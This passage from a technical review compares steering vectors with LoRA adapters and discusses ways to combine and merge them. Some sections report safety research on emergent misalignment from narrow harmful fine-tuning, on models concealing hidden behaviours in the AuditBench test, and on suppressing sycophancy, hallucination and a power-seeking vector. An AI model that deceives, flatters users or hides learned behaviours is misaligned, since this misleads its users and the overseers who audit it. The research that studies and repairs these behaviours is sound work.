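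Composability is the criterion that matters most for replacing many adapters, and Ostermann and colleagues rate LoRA higher on it than steering or trained interventions such as LoReFT. They cite studies that merged separately trained LoRAs without further training, but they add that combining several of them cleanly remains difficult. They rate steering as mixed because vectors that are not at right angles to each other can interfere. Trained interventions get the same rating because few researchers have tested them in combination.

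The ratings summarise many papers with different models and tasks, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive". They also call the interaction between steering and other adaptation methods an open question. Their framework gives a reason to try combinations, but no evidence that the combinations work.

### Training weights and activations at the same time

Adila and colleagues provide a mathematical reason to combine the two. In their example of a block that adds F(x) to its input x, a weight update can change F(x) but not x, while linear steering has to treat the sum as a unit. Using both allows almost any combination of x and F(x). The output is then

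(1 + s)(x + (1 + δ)F(x))

where δ is the change to the weight on F(x) and s is the strength of the steering. For instance, setting δ to −1 removes F(x), and setting s to 1 doubles what is left, so the result is 2x for every input.

In practice, simply training both at once gains little. Early in training, the activation adapter's update is roughly proportional to RYᵀ and the weight update to RFᵀ. The columns of R are the model's remaining errors on the training examples, those of Y are the block's outputs, and those of F are its internal features. Because R comes first in both products, both updates tend to change the output in the directions where it is most wrong. Y and F could differ enough to make the two updates act in different directions, but in a Llama model that Adila and colleagues trained on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, the updates' main directions were almost the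 same.

Their remedy is an orthogonality constraint, which forces the two updates to write at right angles to each other. The activation adapter adds W₂W₁h to the stream, and the LoRA writes through its matrix B. If the columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors that span everything B can write, the constraint replaces W₂ with

(I − VVᵀ)W₂

where I is the identity matrix. For example, if B can write only along (1, 0) and a column of W₂ is (3, 4), the constraint changes that column to (0, 4). Measurements on 100 prompts confirmed that the two changes became nearly perpendicular, and the adapter's matrices remained large enough to have an effect.

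Adila and colleagues tested the method with Llama 3.2-1B, Gemma 3-1B and Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, WinoGrande and BoolQ (yes/no questions about short passages). The results below are averages over the nine combinations of model and task.

| Method | Parameters trained | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 60.9 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.45% | 60.6 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.90% | 61.8 |
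| Activation adapter, rank 64 | 0.34% | 59.3 |
| Rank-8 LoRA and adapter, unconstrained | 0.79% | 60.7 |
| Rank-8 LoRA and adapter, constrained | 0.79% | 61.4 |

The constraint helps, but the benefit of combining the two methods is less clear. Adila and colleagues report gains of up to 3.8 percentage points over either method alone. That figure appears to come from Llama on BoolQ, where the constrained combination scored 88.5% and the rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. The activation adapter alone scored 86.2%, so the combination beat the better of the two methods by 2.3 points. The rank-16 LoRA, slightly larger than the combination, scored 88.4%. Across all nine tests, the combination beat this larger LoRA five times, tied once and lost three times, once by five points.

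In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) instead trained the two parts in sequence, first training a LoRA on BoolQ and merging it into Llama 2-7B, then training a LoReFT intervention at one layer of the merged model. With 20 passes through the data for each stage, this reached 85.47% accuracy and took 9 hours 11 minutes. LoRA alone, with 20 passes, reached 85.05% in 6 hours 52 minutes. The difference in accuracy is about 14 of 3,270 questions.

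With three passes per stage, the combination reached 85.17% in 1 hour 23 minutes. Hill considers this strong evidence that the methods reinforce each other, but he did not test a LoRA after three passes, which might have done just as well.

These gains are too small to justify the added complexity. A developer can merge a LoRA into the weights, but the post-block adapter also acts on the skip connection, which has no weight matrix to merge it into. The combined model therefore needs an extra computation after every layer. A somewhat larger LoRA avoids that computation and did at least as well on average.

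### Steering during training to prevent an unwanted trait

In 2025, researchers in a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits such as sycophancy or hallucination (making up facts). A developer can subtract one while the finished model runs. The researchers also proposed preventative steering, which means adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards.

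Suppose that fitting the training data requires shifting the activations by u + v, where u carries the task and v the unwanted trait. If the developer adds v during training, the weights only have to learn u. When the developer removes v after training, the model can still do the task but doesn't have the trait.

Two of the researchers, Chen and Arditi, compared the two uses of the vector in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. They expected this to encourage hallucination, because a new fact looks much like an invented one to the model. Both kinds of steering brought the hallucination score back to its level before fine-tuning, about 20 out of 100, but had different effects on the new facts.

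| Model | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | about 6% |
| Fine-tuned without steering | 93% |
| Steered during fine-tuning | 79% |
| Steered after fine-tuning | 37% |

Steering during fine-tuning also preserved the MMLU score, while steering afterwards lowered it substantially. Chen and Arditi describe the side effects of preventative steering as minor, but a loss of 14 points would matter to a developer who mainly wanted to teach the model the facts. In a second experiment, they used the method with medical data that did not encourage any bad traits. It did little harm to the MMLU score and reduced the model's existing sycophancy and hallucination to about zero.

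*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, reported weaker results for preventative steering. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that displayed sycophancy or hallucination, which raised the traits to between 89% and 100%. At the highest strength they tried, preventative steering left sycophancy at 28% to 76% and hallucination at 70% to 95%. Two differences could each explain the weaker results: they steered at one layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered at every layer, and Tang and colleagues' data taught the traits directly. They also tested steering at run time, but on the original models, which had never learned the traits, so their results don't show which method is better.

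General ability changed little, with MMLU scores varying by at most 2.1 points across vector strengths for a given model and trait. Refusal of harmful requests changed much more. On HarmBench, a standard safety test, adding the hallucination vector while training Qwen2.5-7B cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%. The training data had weakened refusals, so much of this drop probably reversed that damage. The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. On Llama 3.1-8B, it raised the HarmBench success rate from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with unsafe requests fell on another test. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise.

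The method can also use an adapter in place of a vector. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA on the unwanted trait, kept it frozen and attached while a second LoRA learned the task, and then discarded the first. A random adapter of the same size had almost no effect, so the first LoRA apparently has to have learned the trait. Averaged over nine experiments, the basic version suppressed the unwanted trait more than preventative steering did, but it also preserved less of the wanted one. With a gate on the frozen adapter, the method preserved about as much as preventative steering and still suppressed more. But the confidence intervals are wide, and Riché and colleagues say that the size of the advantage is uncertain. A vector takes less work to make than an extra adapter, so it makes sense to try a vector first.

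### Using a vector to improve what training teaches

In *Steering Vectors as a Training Signal in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Vyas and colleagues (2026) used a vector that points towards the training answers instead of towards an unwanted trait. For each training question, they recorded the model's activations on the reference answer and on its own answer. They averaged the differences to get the vector, added it at a middle layer while training a LoRA, and removed it before testing.

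On GSM8K, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 59.1% with ordinary LoRA training to 62.9%. A version that rotated the activations by a separate amount for each example reached 64.1%, while random noise lowered accuracy to 54.8%. When Chen and colleagues added the average vector at run time to the model with the ordinary LoRA, accuracy fell to 44.4%. In all six combinations of model and task they compared this way, the vector helped during training and hurt at run time. They had not designed it for use at run time, so the result is only weak evidence about steering vectors in general, but it shows that a vector can be useful in training even if it steers the model badly.

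They propose that the vector supplies the style and format of the reference answers, which leaves the LoRA free to learn what makes them correct. Consistent with this, training with the vector changed the activations in a direction almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarity of about −0.05), whereas training without it moved them partly in the vector's direction. The same mechanism would explain preventative steering, where the vector supplies an unwanted trait during training so that the model doesn't learn it. It also suggests that if a developer adds a vector for a wanted behaviour during training and then removes it, the finished model may lack that behaviour.

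The gains were largest when the model learned from a stronger model's long reasoning traces, which differ most from the trained model's own answers. Over three training runs on a set of competition mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 18.1% to 33.5%. The method did not reliably help with programming, where the vector pointed partly away from solutions that passed the tests. With Llama 3.2-3B, the default settings gained almost nothing because a different layer worked best.

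Steering during training takes the developer some extra work, but the finished model is no more complicated than any other fine-tuned model. Steering is attractive as a replacement for adapters because developers can switch vectors off or combine them, and they can't do either after training with this method. It is a way to train better adapters, but a developer still needs one for each domain.

### Steering a model that has already been fine-tuned

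The behaviour stays adjustable only if a developer adds the vector after fine-tuning. Kunda and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that CAA vectors can be combined with fine-tuning. Later studies have mostly used steering to repair models after harmful training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model behave badly in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

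Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, tested whether a vector from a healthy model could repair a damaged one. They computed an honesty direction from the original Llama 3.3-70B, using 50 scenarios in which the model either admitted or concealed a mistake. Their methods steer only the tokens whose activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. If v̂ is the honesty direction with length 1, the position of a token is ρ = h·v̂. When ρ is below the boundary m, one method moves the token to a fixed target s,

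h′ = h + (s − ρ)v̂

and the other reflects it across the boundary. With m = 1 and s = 4, a token at −1 moves to 4 with the first method and to 3 with the second, while a token at 2 stays where it is.

Herbster and colleagues report that steering along this direction restored honesty in a model with emergent misalignment. The steering also doubled the discovery rate on AuditBench, which tests whether models disclose hidden behaviours learned in fine-tuning. So a direction from an aligned model can still work after harmful fine-tuning.

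Further training may repair a model better than steering when the developer has the resources for it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) compares the two in Gemma 3-4B, which can process both images and text. After harmful fine-tuning, the best steering vector lowered the misalignment score to 50.4 and training on harmless examples lowered it to 40.8, but neither removed the misalignment completely.

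A developer with many domains and behaviours would naturally use one adapter for each domain and one vector for each behaviour. Chen and Arditi's experiment with new facts came close to testing this arrangement, because training supplied the knowledge and the vector was supposed to control only hallucination. But the vector also suppressed most of the new facts. A gated or better-trained vector might do less damage, but they tested only a vector that acts on every token.

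The arrangement would also be less efficient if every adapter needed its own set of vectors. Herbster and colleagues could reuse their honesty direction, but *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports weaker transfer for vectors trained on mathematics problems. Vectors moved from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B to the base version produced only 28% of the gain that the base model's own vectors did.

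## Whether separately learned steering vectors can be added together

A developer can use N steering vectors to produce any combination of N behaviours only if the vectors keep their effects when added together. Experiments since 2024 have found that plain addition often weakens the behaviours or lowers the quality of the generated text. Several newer methods reduce these problems, but the most successful one needs extra training for each combination.

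### How steering vectors interfere

Let v₁ and v₂ be steering vectors of length 1, and suppose a developer adds each of them at strength 8. The activation moves by 8v₁ + 8v₂. The distance it moves along v₁ is

(8v₁ + 8v₂)·v₁ = 8 + 8c

where c is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. If c is −0.3, the distance is 8 − 2.4 = 5.6, and the distance along v₂ is the same. Each behaviour gets only 70% of the intended push. If c were +0.3, each would get 10.4, which may be too much.

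The developer could make up the loss by raising both strengths to about 11.4. The total shift would then have a length of 13.5 instead of 9.5, but a longer shift does not always produce more of the behaviour. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of a power-seeking vector peaked when the vector was scaled to about half its original length, then declined at greater lengths.

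Steering vectors at right angles to each other do not cancel, but each one added increases the total shift. Four such vectors, each at strength 8, shift the activation by √(4 × 8²) = 16. Each behaviour gets its full 8, but the activation moves twice as far as it would for one behaviour. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) reports a median residual stream length between 11.4 and 11.9 for the two Llama models tested, so a shift of 16 would be longer than the median activation.

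The extra length matters because a transformer rescales the stream before each attention and feed-forward block. Suppose an activation has length 12 and is at right angles to all four vectors. Adding one vector at strength 8 makes the length √(12² + 8²) ≈ 14.4, and the part along that vector is 8/14.4 ≈ 0.55 of the total. Adding all four at that strength makes the length 20, and the part along each vector falls to 0.40 of the total. The activation's original content falls from 0.83 of the total length to 0.60.

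Later layers can also mix directions that start out separate. For example, a neuron might compute max(0, p + q − 10), where p and q are the residual stream's components along two perpendicular steering vectors. If p and q are both 0 at first, adding either vector alone at strength 8 leaves the neuron's output at 0. Adding both at that strength raises it to 6, an effect that testing each vector separately would not reveal.

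Real steering vectors are often far from perpendicular. In Llama 3.2-3B, *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi et al., 2026) measured a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for a concise and an expert tone, and 0.46 between those for a casual and an empathetic one. Vectors also differ in length. In one set for character traits, the longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at one layer. If two vectors differed that much in length and had a cosine of −0.45, adding both would move the activation along the shorter vector by 1 − 0.45 × 2.8 = −0.26 times that vector's length, away from the behaviour the shorter vector was meant to produce. Scaling all vectors to length 1 prevents this, but the developer then has to choose a strength for each one, and the best choices depend on each other.

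Ogasawara and colleagues give the example of a model that talks to patients, which should be warm without being sycophantic. However, the vectors for these two traits point in similar directions. The table shows how often the model displayed each trait, in per cent.

| Intervention | Sycophancy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| Subtract the sycophancy vector | 46.0 | 26.5 |
| Add the warmth vector | 84.5 | 66.0 |
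| Both | 51.5 | 30.0 |
| Both, in converted coordinates | 51.5 | 43.0 |

Subtracting the sycophancy vector removed more than half of the warmth, and adding the warmth vector restored very little of it. The last row shows the remedy that Ogasawara and colleagues propose. It describes each activation by its coordinates along the steering vectors and sets each coordinate to a chosen value. If v₁ is (1, 0) and v₂ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2.2, 1.6) equals v₁ + 2v₂, so its coordinates are 1 and 2. Setting the first coordinate to 3 changes the activation to (4.2, 1.6) and leaves the second coordinate at 2.

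However, the dot product of the activation with v₂ still rises, from 2.6 to 3.8. The benefit has to come from better choices of how far to move an activation, because converting the coordinates does not change the directions in which the method can move it. Warmth also stayed well below its original 61.5%. Ogasawara and colleagues think the two traits are partly inseparable. If so, no choice of vectors would fully solve the problem.

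### The first experiments

Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) ran an early test of combined vectors in *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*. They computed CAA vectors for five tendencies in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: wealth-seeking, agreeableness, preferring immediate rewards, political sycophancy and opposition to immigration. They merged all five into a single vector by summing or averaging them, with and without the strengths that had worked best for each vector alone. They applied the merged vector at layer 15 and measured how often the model's multiple-choice answers matched each tendency.

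Only the preference for immediate rewards kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. Wealth-seeking lost nearly all of its effect, and opposition to immigration tended to move the wrong way. Averaging divides each vector's contribution by five, which probably explains some of these results, but summing the vectors also worked poorly.

Adding each vector at a different layer, from 11 to 15, worked better than merging the vectors. The effects on wealth-seeking and immediate rewards were about as large as with single vectors. The effects on agreeableness and immigration were smaller and less stable, and the sycophancy vector had no effect, just as it had none when used alone. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy in predicting the next token of ordinary text fell by only a few percentage points. Van der Weij and colleagues had expected a vector at one layer to disturb those at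 later layers, but they found this less of a problem than merging.

In *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024) varied the strength of the vectors from token to token instead of separating the vectors by layer. They edited the attention heads of Mistral 7B to control the language of an answer together with either informality or a safety-related property. Steering only the first token was not enough to keep the answer in Italian. Asked in English for two types of desert, the model began with the Italian "Due" (two) but continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Steering every token at high strength produced Italian words that made no sense together.

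Their method chooses a new strength for each property at every token. It runs the model once without steering and once with strong steering, and keeps only the most likely next tokens from each run. The strength is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities, up to a maximum of 2. This divergence is

Σ p ln(p/q)

where p is a token's probability without steering and q its probability with steering. Suppose the unsteered model gives an English word a probability of 0.9 and an Italian word 0.1, and steering reverses these numbers. The divergence is 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76, which calls for strong steering. After a few Italian words, both runs might give the Italian word 0.95. The divergence is then 0 and the steering stops.

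In most cases, Scalena, Sarti and Nissim's method gave the best balance between the two properties and fluent text. The strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens, so much of the steering applied at a constant strength is unnecessary. But they tested only one model, and the extra run the method needs slows down generation. The method also calculates each strength separately, without considering how steering one property changes the activations that the other vector acts on.

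### Adding each vector at its own layer

In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested when plain addition works. They computed mean-difference vectors for language, conciseness and refusal in four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and tried each vector at four layers and five strengths. Language vectors worked best at the earliest of the four layers, while conciseness and refusal vectors generally worked best nearer the middle of the model. In Llama 3.1-8B, for instance, they added language vectors at layer 6 and the others at layer 14.

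Combining the language and refusal vectors, or all three vectors, did better on average than a prompt with the corresponding instructions on all four models. But these comparisons favour steering, because safety training makes a model resist a one-line instruction about refusal. When Kang and colleagues combined language with conciseness, which a prompt can easily control, the prompt generally did better. The results for this pair also varied more across languages.

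Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors may have to be nearly perpendicular to combine well. The cosine between the language and refusal vectors was close to zero, while the language and conciseness vectors were slightly similar in late layers. In one Qwen model, adding the refusal vector reduced success in German and Russian, the languages whose vectors were most similar to it in late layers. Kang and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The experiments don't show how much using separate layers helped, because they compared the method with prompts, not with the same vectors at a single layer. When all three vectors were combined, the conciseness and refusal vectors shared a layer.

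### Training the vectors together

MAT-Steer, the joint training method of Nguyen and colleagues, changes an activation h to

h′ = h + Σₜ Gₜ(h) θₜ

where θₜ is the vector for behaviour t and Gₜ(h) is a gate between 0 and 1. The gates can keep vectors apart by opening at different tokens. In the question "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for reducing bias should open at "harmed" and stay almost closed at "the".

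The training data consist of activations from good and bad examples of each behaviour. The main objective is to make the edited activations from bad examples resemble those from good ones. It compares whole distributions, not just averages, and does not require a good and a bad answer to the same question. Three penalties discourage interference:

- The first keeps gates closed for activations that are already good.
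- Another keeps most gates closed for the bad ones, so that few vectors act on the same token.
- The last is the squared cosine similarity of each pair of vectors, which is 0.09 for a cosine of −0.3 and 0 for perpendicular vectors.

MAT-Steer also restores each activation's original length after the edit. If the vectors add (5, 2) to an activation of (3, 4), the result is (8, 6), which has length 10 instead of 5, so the method halves it to (4, 3). This prevents activations from growing longer when many vectors are added, but it also shrinks the rest of the activation.

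Nguyen and colleagues trained MAT-Steer on truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. They report an average accuracy gain of 3% over existing steering and fine-tuning methods, and MAT-Steer matched fine-tuning with less than 20% of the training data. In a test of qualities such as helpfulness and coherence, its answers won 71.56% of comparisons against inference-time intervention and 55.82% against the best competing steering method.

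Other researchers have had less success with MAT-Steer. When Ghasemi and colleagues applied it to pairs of character traits in Llama 3.1-8B, the average trait score rose only from 1.42 to 1.51 out of 10. Gurgurov and colleagues found the training hard to tune and often saw little effect on the second behaviour, though they say this does not prove the method ineffective. Competing objectives probably make MAT-Steer sensitive to its settings, which is a disadvantage for a developer who must retrain it for every new set of behaviours.

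### Using a classifier's gradient

K-Steering, a method from 2025, replaces fixed vectors with a classifier that predicts which of K behaviours an activation reflects. At run time, the method calculates the gradient of these predictions, the direction in which a small change to the activation would most increase the predictions for the wanted behaviours, and moves the activation that way.

The gradient of a linear classifier with score w·h is w for every activation, so it is an ordinary steering vector. A nonlinear classifier can give different directions for different activations. For example, if activations had two numbers and the score were their product, the gradient would be (3, 1) at the activation (1, 3) and (1, 3) at the activation (3, 1). Since one classifier covers all the behaviours, its gradient can account for how they overlap. But the developer must retrain the classifier whenever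 the set of behaviours changes, and generating each token requires a forward and backward pass through the classifier.

K-Steering performed poorly in two later comparisons, both by researchers with competing methods. Ghasemi and colleagues found that it raised the score for pairs of traits in Llama 3.2-3B from 1.76 to only 1.87. Gurgurov and colleagues found that it scored 43.2 out of 100, lower than constant steering vectors. However, they say their version used a linear classifier, which removes most of the flexibility that distinguishes K-Steering from ordinary steering.

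### Rotating activations in a shared subspace

ORBIT, a method from Ghasemi and colleagues, needs no training. It changes the direction of part of an activation but not its length.

1. **Build a shared subspace.** For each behaviour, take the mean-difference vector and the main direction in which individual examples differ from that mean. Together, these directions span a small subspace, with at most 2K dimensions for K behaviours.
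2. **Find the behaviours that need correcting.** If b is a behaviour's direction with length 1, its gate is max(0, −h·b). The gate is zero when the activation already points towards the behaviour.
3. **Choose a target.** Multiply each direction by its gate, add up the results and scale the sum to length 1.
4. **Rotate.** Turn the part of the activation inside the subspace to point along the target, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

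Suppose the part inside the subspace is (−3, −4, 12), where the first two numbers measure two behaviours and the third measures other variation. The gates are 3 and 4, so the target direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The rotation keeps the length at 13 and gives (7.8, 10.4, 0). Both behaviours now have positive values, but the value for other variation has fallen from 12 to 0.

ORBIT's rotation does not lengthen activations, so ORBIT can act before every attention and feed-forward block. An optional boost then adds a multiple of ordinary steering vectors. Ghasemi and colleagues tested combinations of five conversational tones and of five character traits, with GPT-4o mini scoring each target from 0 to 10. These are the average scores for Llama 3.2-3B.

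| Targets | Unsteered | Summed CAA vectors | K-Steering | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tone | 3.80 | 5.75 | 4.59 | 6.11 |
| Two tones | 5.06 | 5.72 | 4.91 | 5.94 |
| Three tones | 5.22 | 5.49 | 4.96 | 5.79 |
| One trait | 1.43 | 2.69 | 1.90 | 3.99 |
| Two traits | 1.76 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 4.03 |
| Three traits | 1.92 | 2.33 | 1.92 | 3.75 |

ORBIT did best in every row, and its advantage was much larger for traits. But the gains over the unsteered model shrink as the number of targets grows. With three tones, ORBIT improved the average by about half a point, while the tone that fared worst fell by about one point. Part of the shrinkage may come from the judge, because the unsteered scores rise from 3.80 to 5.22 across the three rows. They should be the same, since each tone occurs equally often in every row.

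For pairs of traits in Qwen2.5-7B, rotation also accounted for less than half of ORBIT's improvement. Rotation alone raised the score from about 1.7 to 2.4, and the boost, which adds vectors, raised it further to 3.5. But combining the behaviours in one subspace does seem to help. When Ghasemi and colleagues rotated separately for empathy and sycophancy and added the resulting changes, the scores hardly moved from 6.75 and 1.94. With ORBIT they rose to 8.75 and 3.44.

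### Training gates for each combination

Gurgurov and colleagues ran the broadest test of composition in October 2026. They used nine models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, nine languages and seven behavioural attributes, including formality, humour, truthfulness and refusal. Each attribute has two opposite directions, such as funny and serious, which gives 14 behaviours and 126 language-behaviour pairs.

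For each language and behaviour, they computed a mean-difference vector d at every layer and scaled it to length 1. They kept these vectors fixed and trained only the gates,

α = w·h + b

where w is a trained vector and b a trained number. Unlike the gates in MAT-Steer, these can take any value, including negative ones, so the same vector can push forwards at one token and backwards at the next. The researchers compared three ways of training gates for a pair:

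- **Separate:** Train each gate with only its own vector active, then use both without further training.
- **Sequential:** Keep the first gate as it is and train the second while both vectors are active.
- **Joint:** Start from the two separately trained gates and continue training both while both vectors are active.

Each score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of success at each target and, for most attributes, the relevance of the answer. The knowledge column gives average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, for two Llama models steered with a sample of the pairs.

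| Method | One language or behaviour | Language and behaviour together | Knowledge with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | – | – | 70.7 |
| Prompt | 80.3 | 72.4 | not tested |
| Constant CAA vectors | 74.8 | 49.6 | 41.6 |
| Separate gates | 84.1 | 64.8 | 62.1 |
| Sequential gates | – | 78.3 | not tested |
| Joint gates | – | 82.5 | 63.9 |
| K-Steering | not tested | 43.2 | not tested |
| ORBIT | not tested | 48.2 | not tested |

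The separately trained gates are the fairest test of whether a developer can learn behaviours independently and combine them later. They scored higher than the prompt on single targets, but their score fell by almost 20 points when targets were combined, which put it below the prompt's. The prompt's score also fell, by about eight points, so some of the drop may reflect the harder task and stricter scoring. Training the gates jointly removed nearly all of the drop. When three targets were combined, the jointly trained gates averaged at least 80 on every model.

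The constant vectors failed even though vectors for different attributes were nearly perpendicular, so being nearly perpendicular is not enough for vectors to combine well. But Gurgurov and colleagues applied the constant vectors at every layer, which is a severe test. In Llama 3.1-8B, adding two vectors this way reduced the knowledge score from 74.6% to 32.0%, about what guessing would give. Adding each vector at a single well-chosen layer, as Kang and colleagues did, might have caused less damage, but the study did not test that method.

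On the knowledge tests, most of the improvement over constant vectors came from using gates, whether joint or separate. With two targets, joint gates scored only 1.8 points higher than separate ones. With three, joint gates scored 61.2%, separate gates 53.2%, and constant vectors 39.2%. Even joint gates scored about seven points below the unsteered model when two targets were active.

Joint training made both gates more active at the same time, instead of making them alternate, and they more often had opposite signs. In Llama 3.1-8B, they had the same sign in 71% of cases before joint training and 39% afterwards. A gate trained alone cannot learn such adjustments because the other vector is absent during its training.

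The gates' lead over prompting is less general than the averages suggest. The prompt was a single sentence listing the targets, and two of the 14 behaviours went directly against the models' safety training. Without those two, the prompt leads on single targets, averaging 86.8 to the gates' 84.8. For combinations of three targets in Aya-Expanse-8B, one of the nine models, joint gates averaged 86.6 and the prompt 77.1, but excluding the combinations that steer refusal narrows the gap to 86.2 and 84.6.

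Prompting also handled unfamiliar input better. When users wrote in seven languages that the gates had not been trained on, the prompt scored 79, joint gates scored 68 or 69, and constant vectors scored 45 to 47.

### What joint training does to the promised saving

The best results required a separate training run for each of the 126 pairs. A developer with 20 behaviours would have 190 possible pairs, 1,140 possible triples and more than a million combinations in total. The steering vectors can be reused, but the gates that make them work together must be retrained for each combination, which offsets part of the saving in training that makes steering vectors attractive.

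Training a pair of gates took only 60 examples and about four and a half minutes on one A100 data-centre chip. At that rate, 190 pairs would take about 14 hours, not counting the search for good settings, and a million combinations would take nearly nine years. The developer could train only the combinations that users request, but then users would have to wait for each new combination to be trained.

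The separately trained gates are still useful as a starting point for joint training. When Gurgurov and colleagues started from random gates instead in Llama 3.1-8B, the score fell from 83.2 to 72.1. Sequential training suits a developer who adds one behaviour at a time, because it leaves the existing gate unchanged, but it scored about four points lower than joint training. The researchers report it only for pairs, so it is not yet known whether it would work as well for adding an eleventh behaviour to ten others.

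The gates also make steering more like using an adapter, because a rank-1 LoRA is in effect a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. Joint gates therefore resemble very small adapters that a developer trains separately for each combination.

Gurgurov and colleagues did not test joint gates against a LoRA trained on the same 60 examples for each combination, or against two separately trained LoRAs merged into one. Their results therefore show that joint gates combine behaviours better than other steering methods, but don't show whether they do so better than adapters.

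## Combined steering vectors compared with merged adapters

Few studies have tested combined steering vectors and merged adapters on the same behaviours. In two tests from 2026, merged adapters did much better than combinations of separately learned vectors, although neither test gave both methods equal conditions. One steering method has beaten merged adapters, but it trains all its vectors together.

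### How merging methods reduce conflicts

Task arithmetic merges adapters by adding their weight updates. *Preference-Aligned LoRA Merging* (2026) notes that merging LoRA adapters directly often works poorly because the updates for different tasks are badly aligned. For example, two adapters can change the same weight in opposite directions.

Suppose three adapters change one weight by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.7. The sum is +0.2, a smaller change than any of the adapters makes alone. The merging method TIES (trim, elect sign and merge) handles such a conflict in three steps:

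1. **Trim.** Set the smallest changes in each adapter to zero, typically keeping the largest 20%.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, compare the total positive change with the total negative change. Here +0.9 outweighs −0.7.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes with the winning sign, which gives +0.45.

TIES discards the −0.7, so the third adapter no longer affects this weight.

DARE (drop and rescale) makes collisions rarer by randomly deleting most entries of each update. It enlarges the remaining entries so that the expected change to each weight stays the same. If it deletes 90% of the entries, it multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Two adapters that each changed every weight will then overlap on only about 1% of the weights (0.1 × 0.1). A developer can add up the thinned updates or merge them with TIES.

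Comparing signs weight by weight can also suggest a conflict where there is none. Suppose one adapter changes two weights by (1, 1) and another by (2, −2). These changes are perpendicular, so simple addition preserves both, but TIES would discard the 1 in the second position because its sign is opposite to that of the −2. KnOTS avoids this by applying a singular value decomposition to all the adapters together, which gives them a shared set of perpendicular directions. In this example, the directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and each adapter acts along only one of them. A developer then uses an existing merging method in the new coordinates, as *OrthAlign* (2025) explains.

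These refinements don't always beat simple addition. Kunda and colleagues trained adapters for three writing styles in three models, merged them, and measured how often the intended styles appeared.

| Merging method | Average adherence (%) |
|---|---|
| DARE with task arithmetic | 78.5 |
| Task arithmetic | 78.2 |
| DARE with TIES | 77.8 |
| KnOTS with TIES | 64.6 |
| TIES | 60.9 |

Kunda and colleagues used each method's recommended settings without tuning them for these styles. TIES probably did badly because it discarded 80% of each update without scaling up the rest. After DARE has deleted 90% of the entries, the trimming step in TIES has nothing left to remove.

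Conflicts may matter more when more adapters are merged. *Personality Vector* (2025) merged five weight updates, one per personality trait. The correlation between the chosen strength and the measured trait fell from about 0.9 with a single update to about 0.58 with all five merged without DARE. Task arithmetic with DARE gave the highest correlation when the models generated text, and TIES with DARE did about as well as a prompt.

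### A test with exact requirements

*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2026) compared merged adapters, steering vectors and prompts on 15 requirements that a program can check, such as answering in French, using 10 to 50 words, and writing in lower case. Each combination of requirements had 1,000 test prompts, and an answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement in the combination. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-8B in per cent.

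| Method | Two behaviours, "seen" | Two behaviours, "unseen" | Three behaviours, "seen" | Three behaviours, "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| LM-Steer | 18.1 | 13.4 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Merged LoRA adapters (DARE) | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Steering tokens | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
| Steering tokens and instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

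LM-Steer is an activation intervention that applies a trained linear change just before the model scores the next token. The "seen" combinations use only the 11 behaviours used to train the steering-token method. Each "unseen" combination includes at least one of the other four behaviours.

A steering token is a trained embedding that the developer places after the user's prompt, like an extra word. The model's attention heads process it along with the rest of the text. Despite its name, it is more like a compressed prompt than a steering vector, and it is not an activation intervention because nothing edits the activations inside the network.

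Radevski and colleagues first trained one embedding per behaviour. They gave the model a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", and recorded its probabilities for each next token. They then replaced the instruction with the embedding and adjusted the embedding until the model gave similar probabilities.

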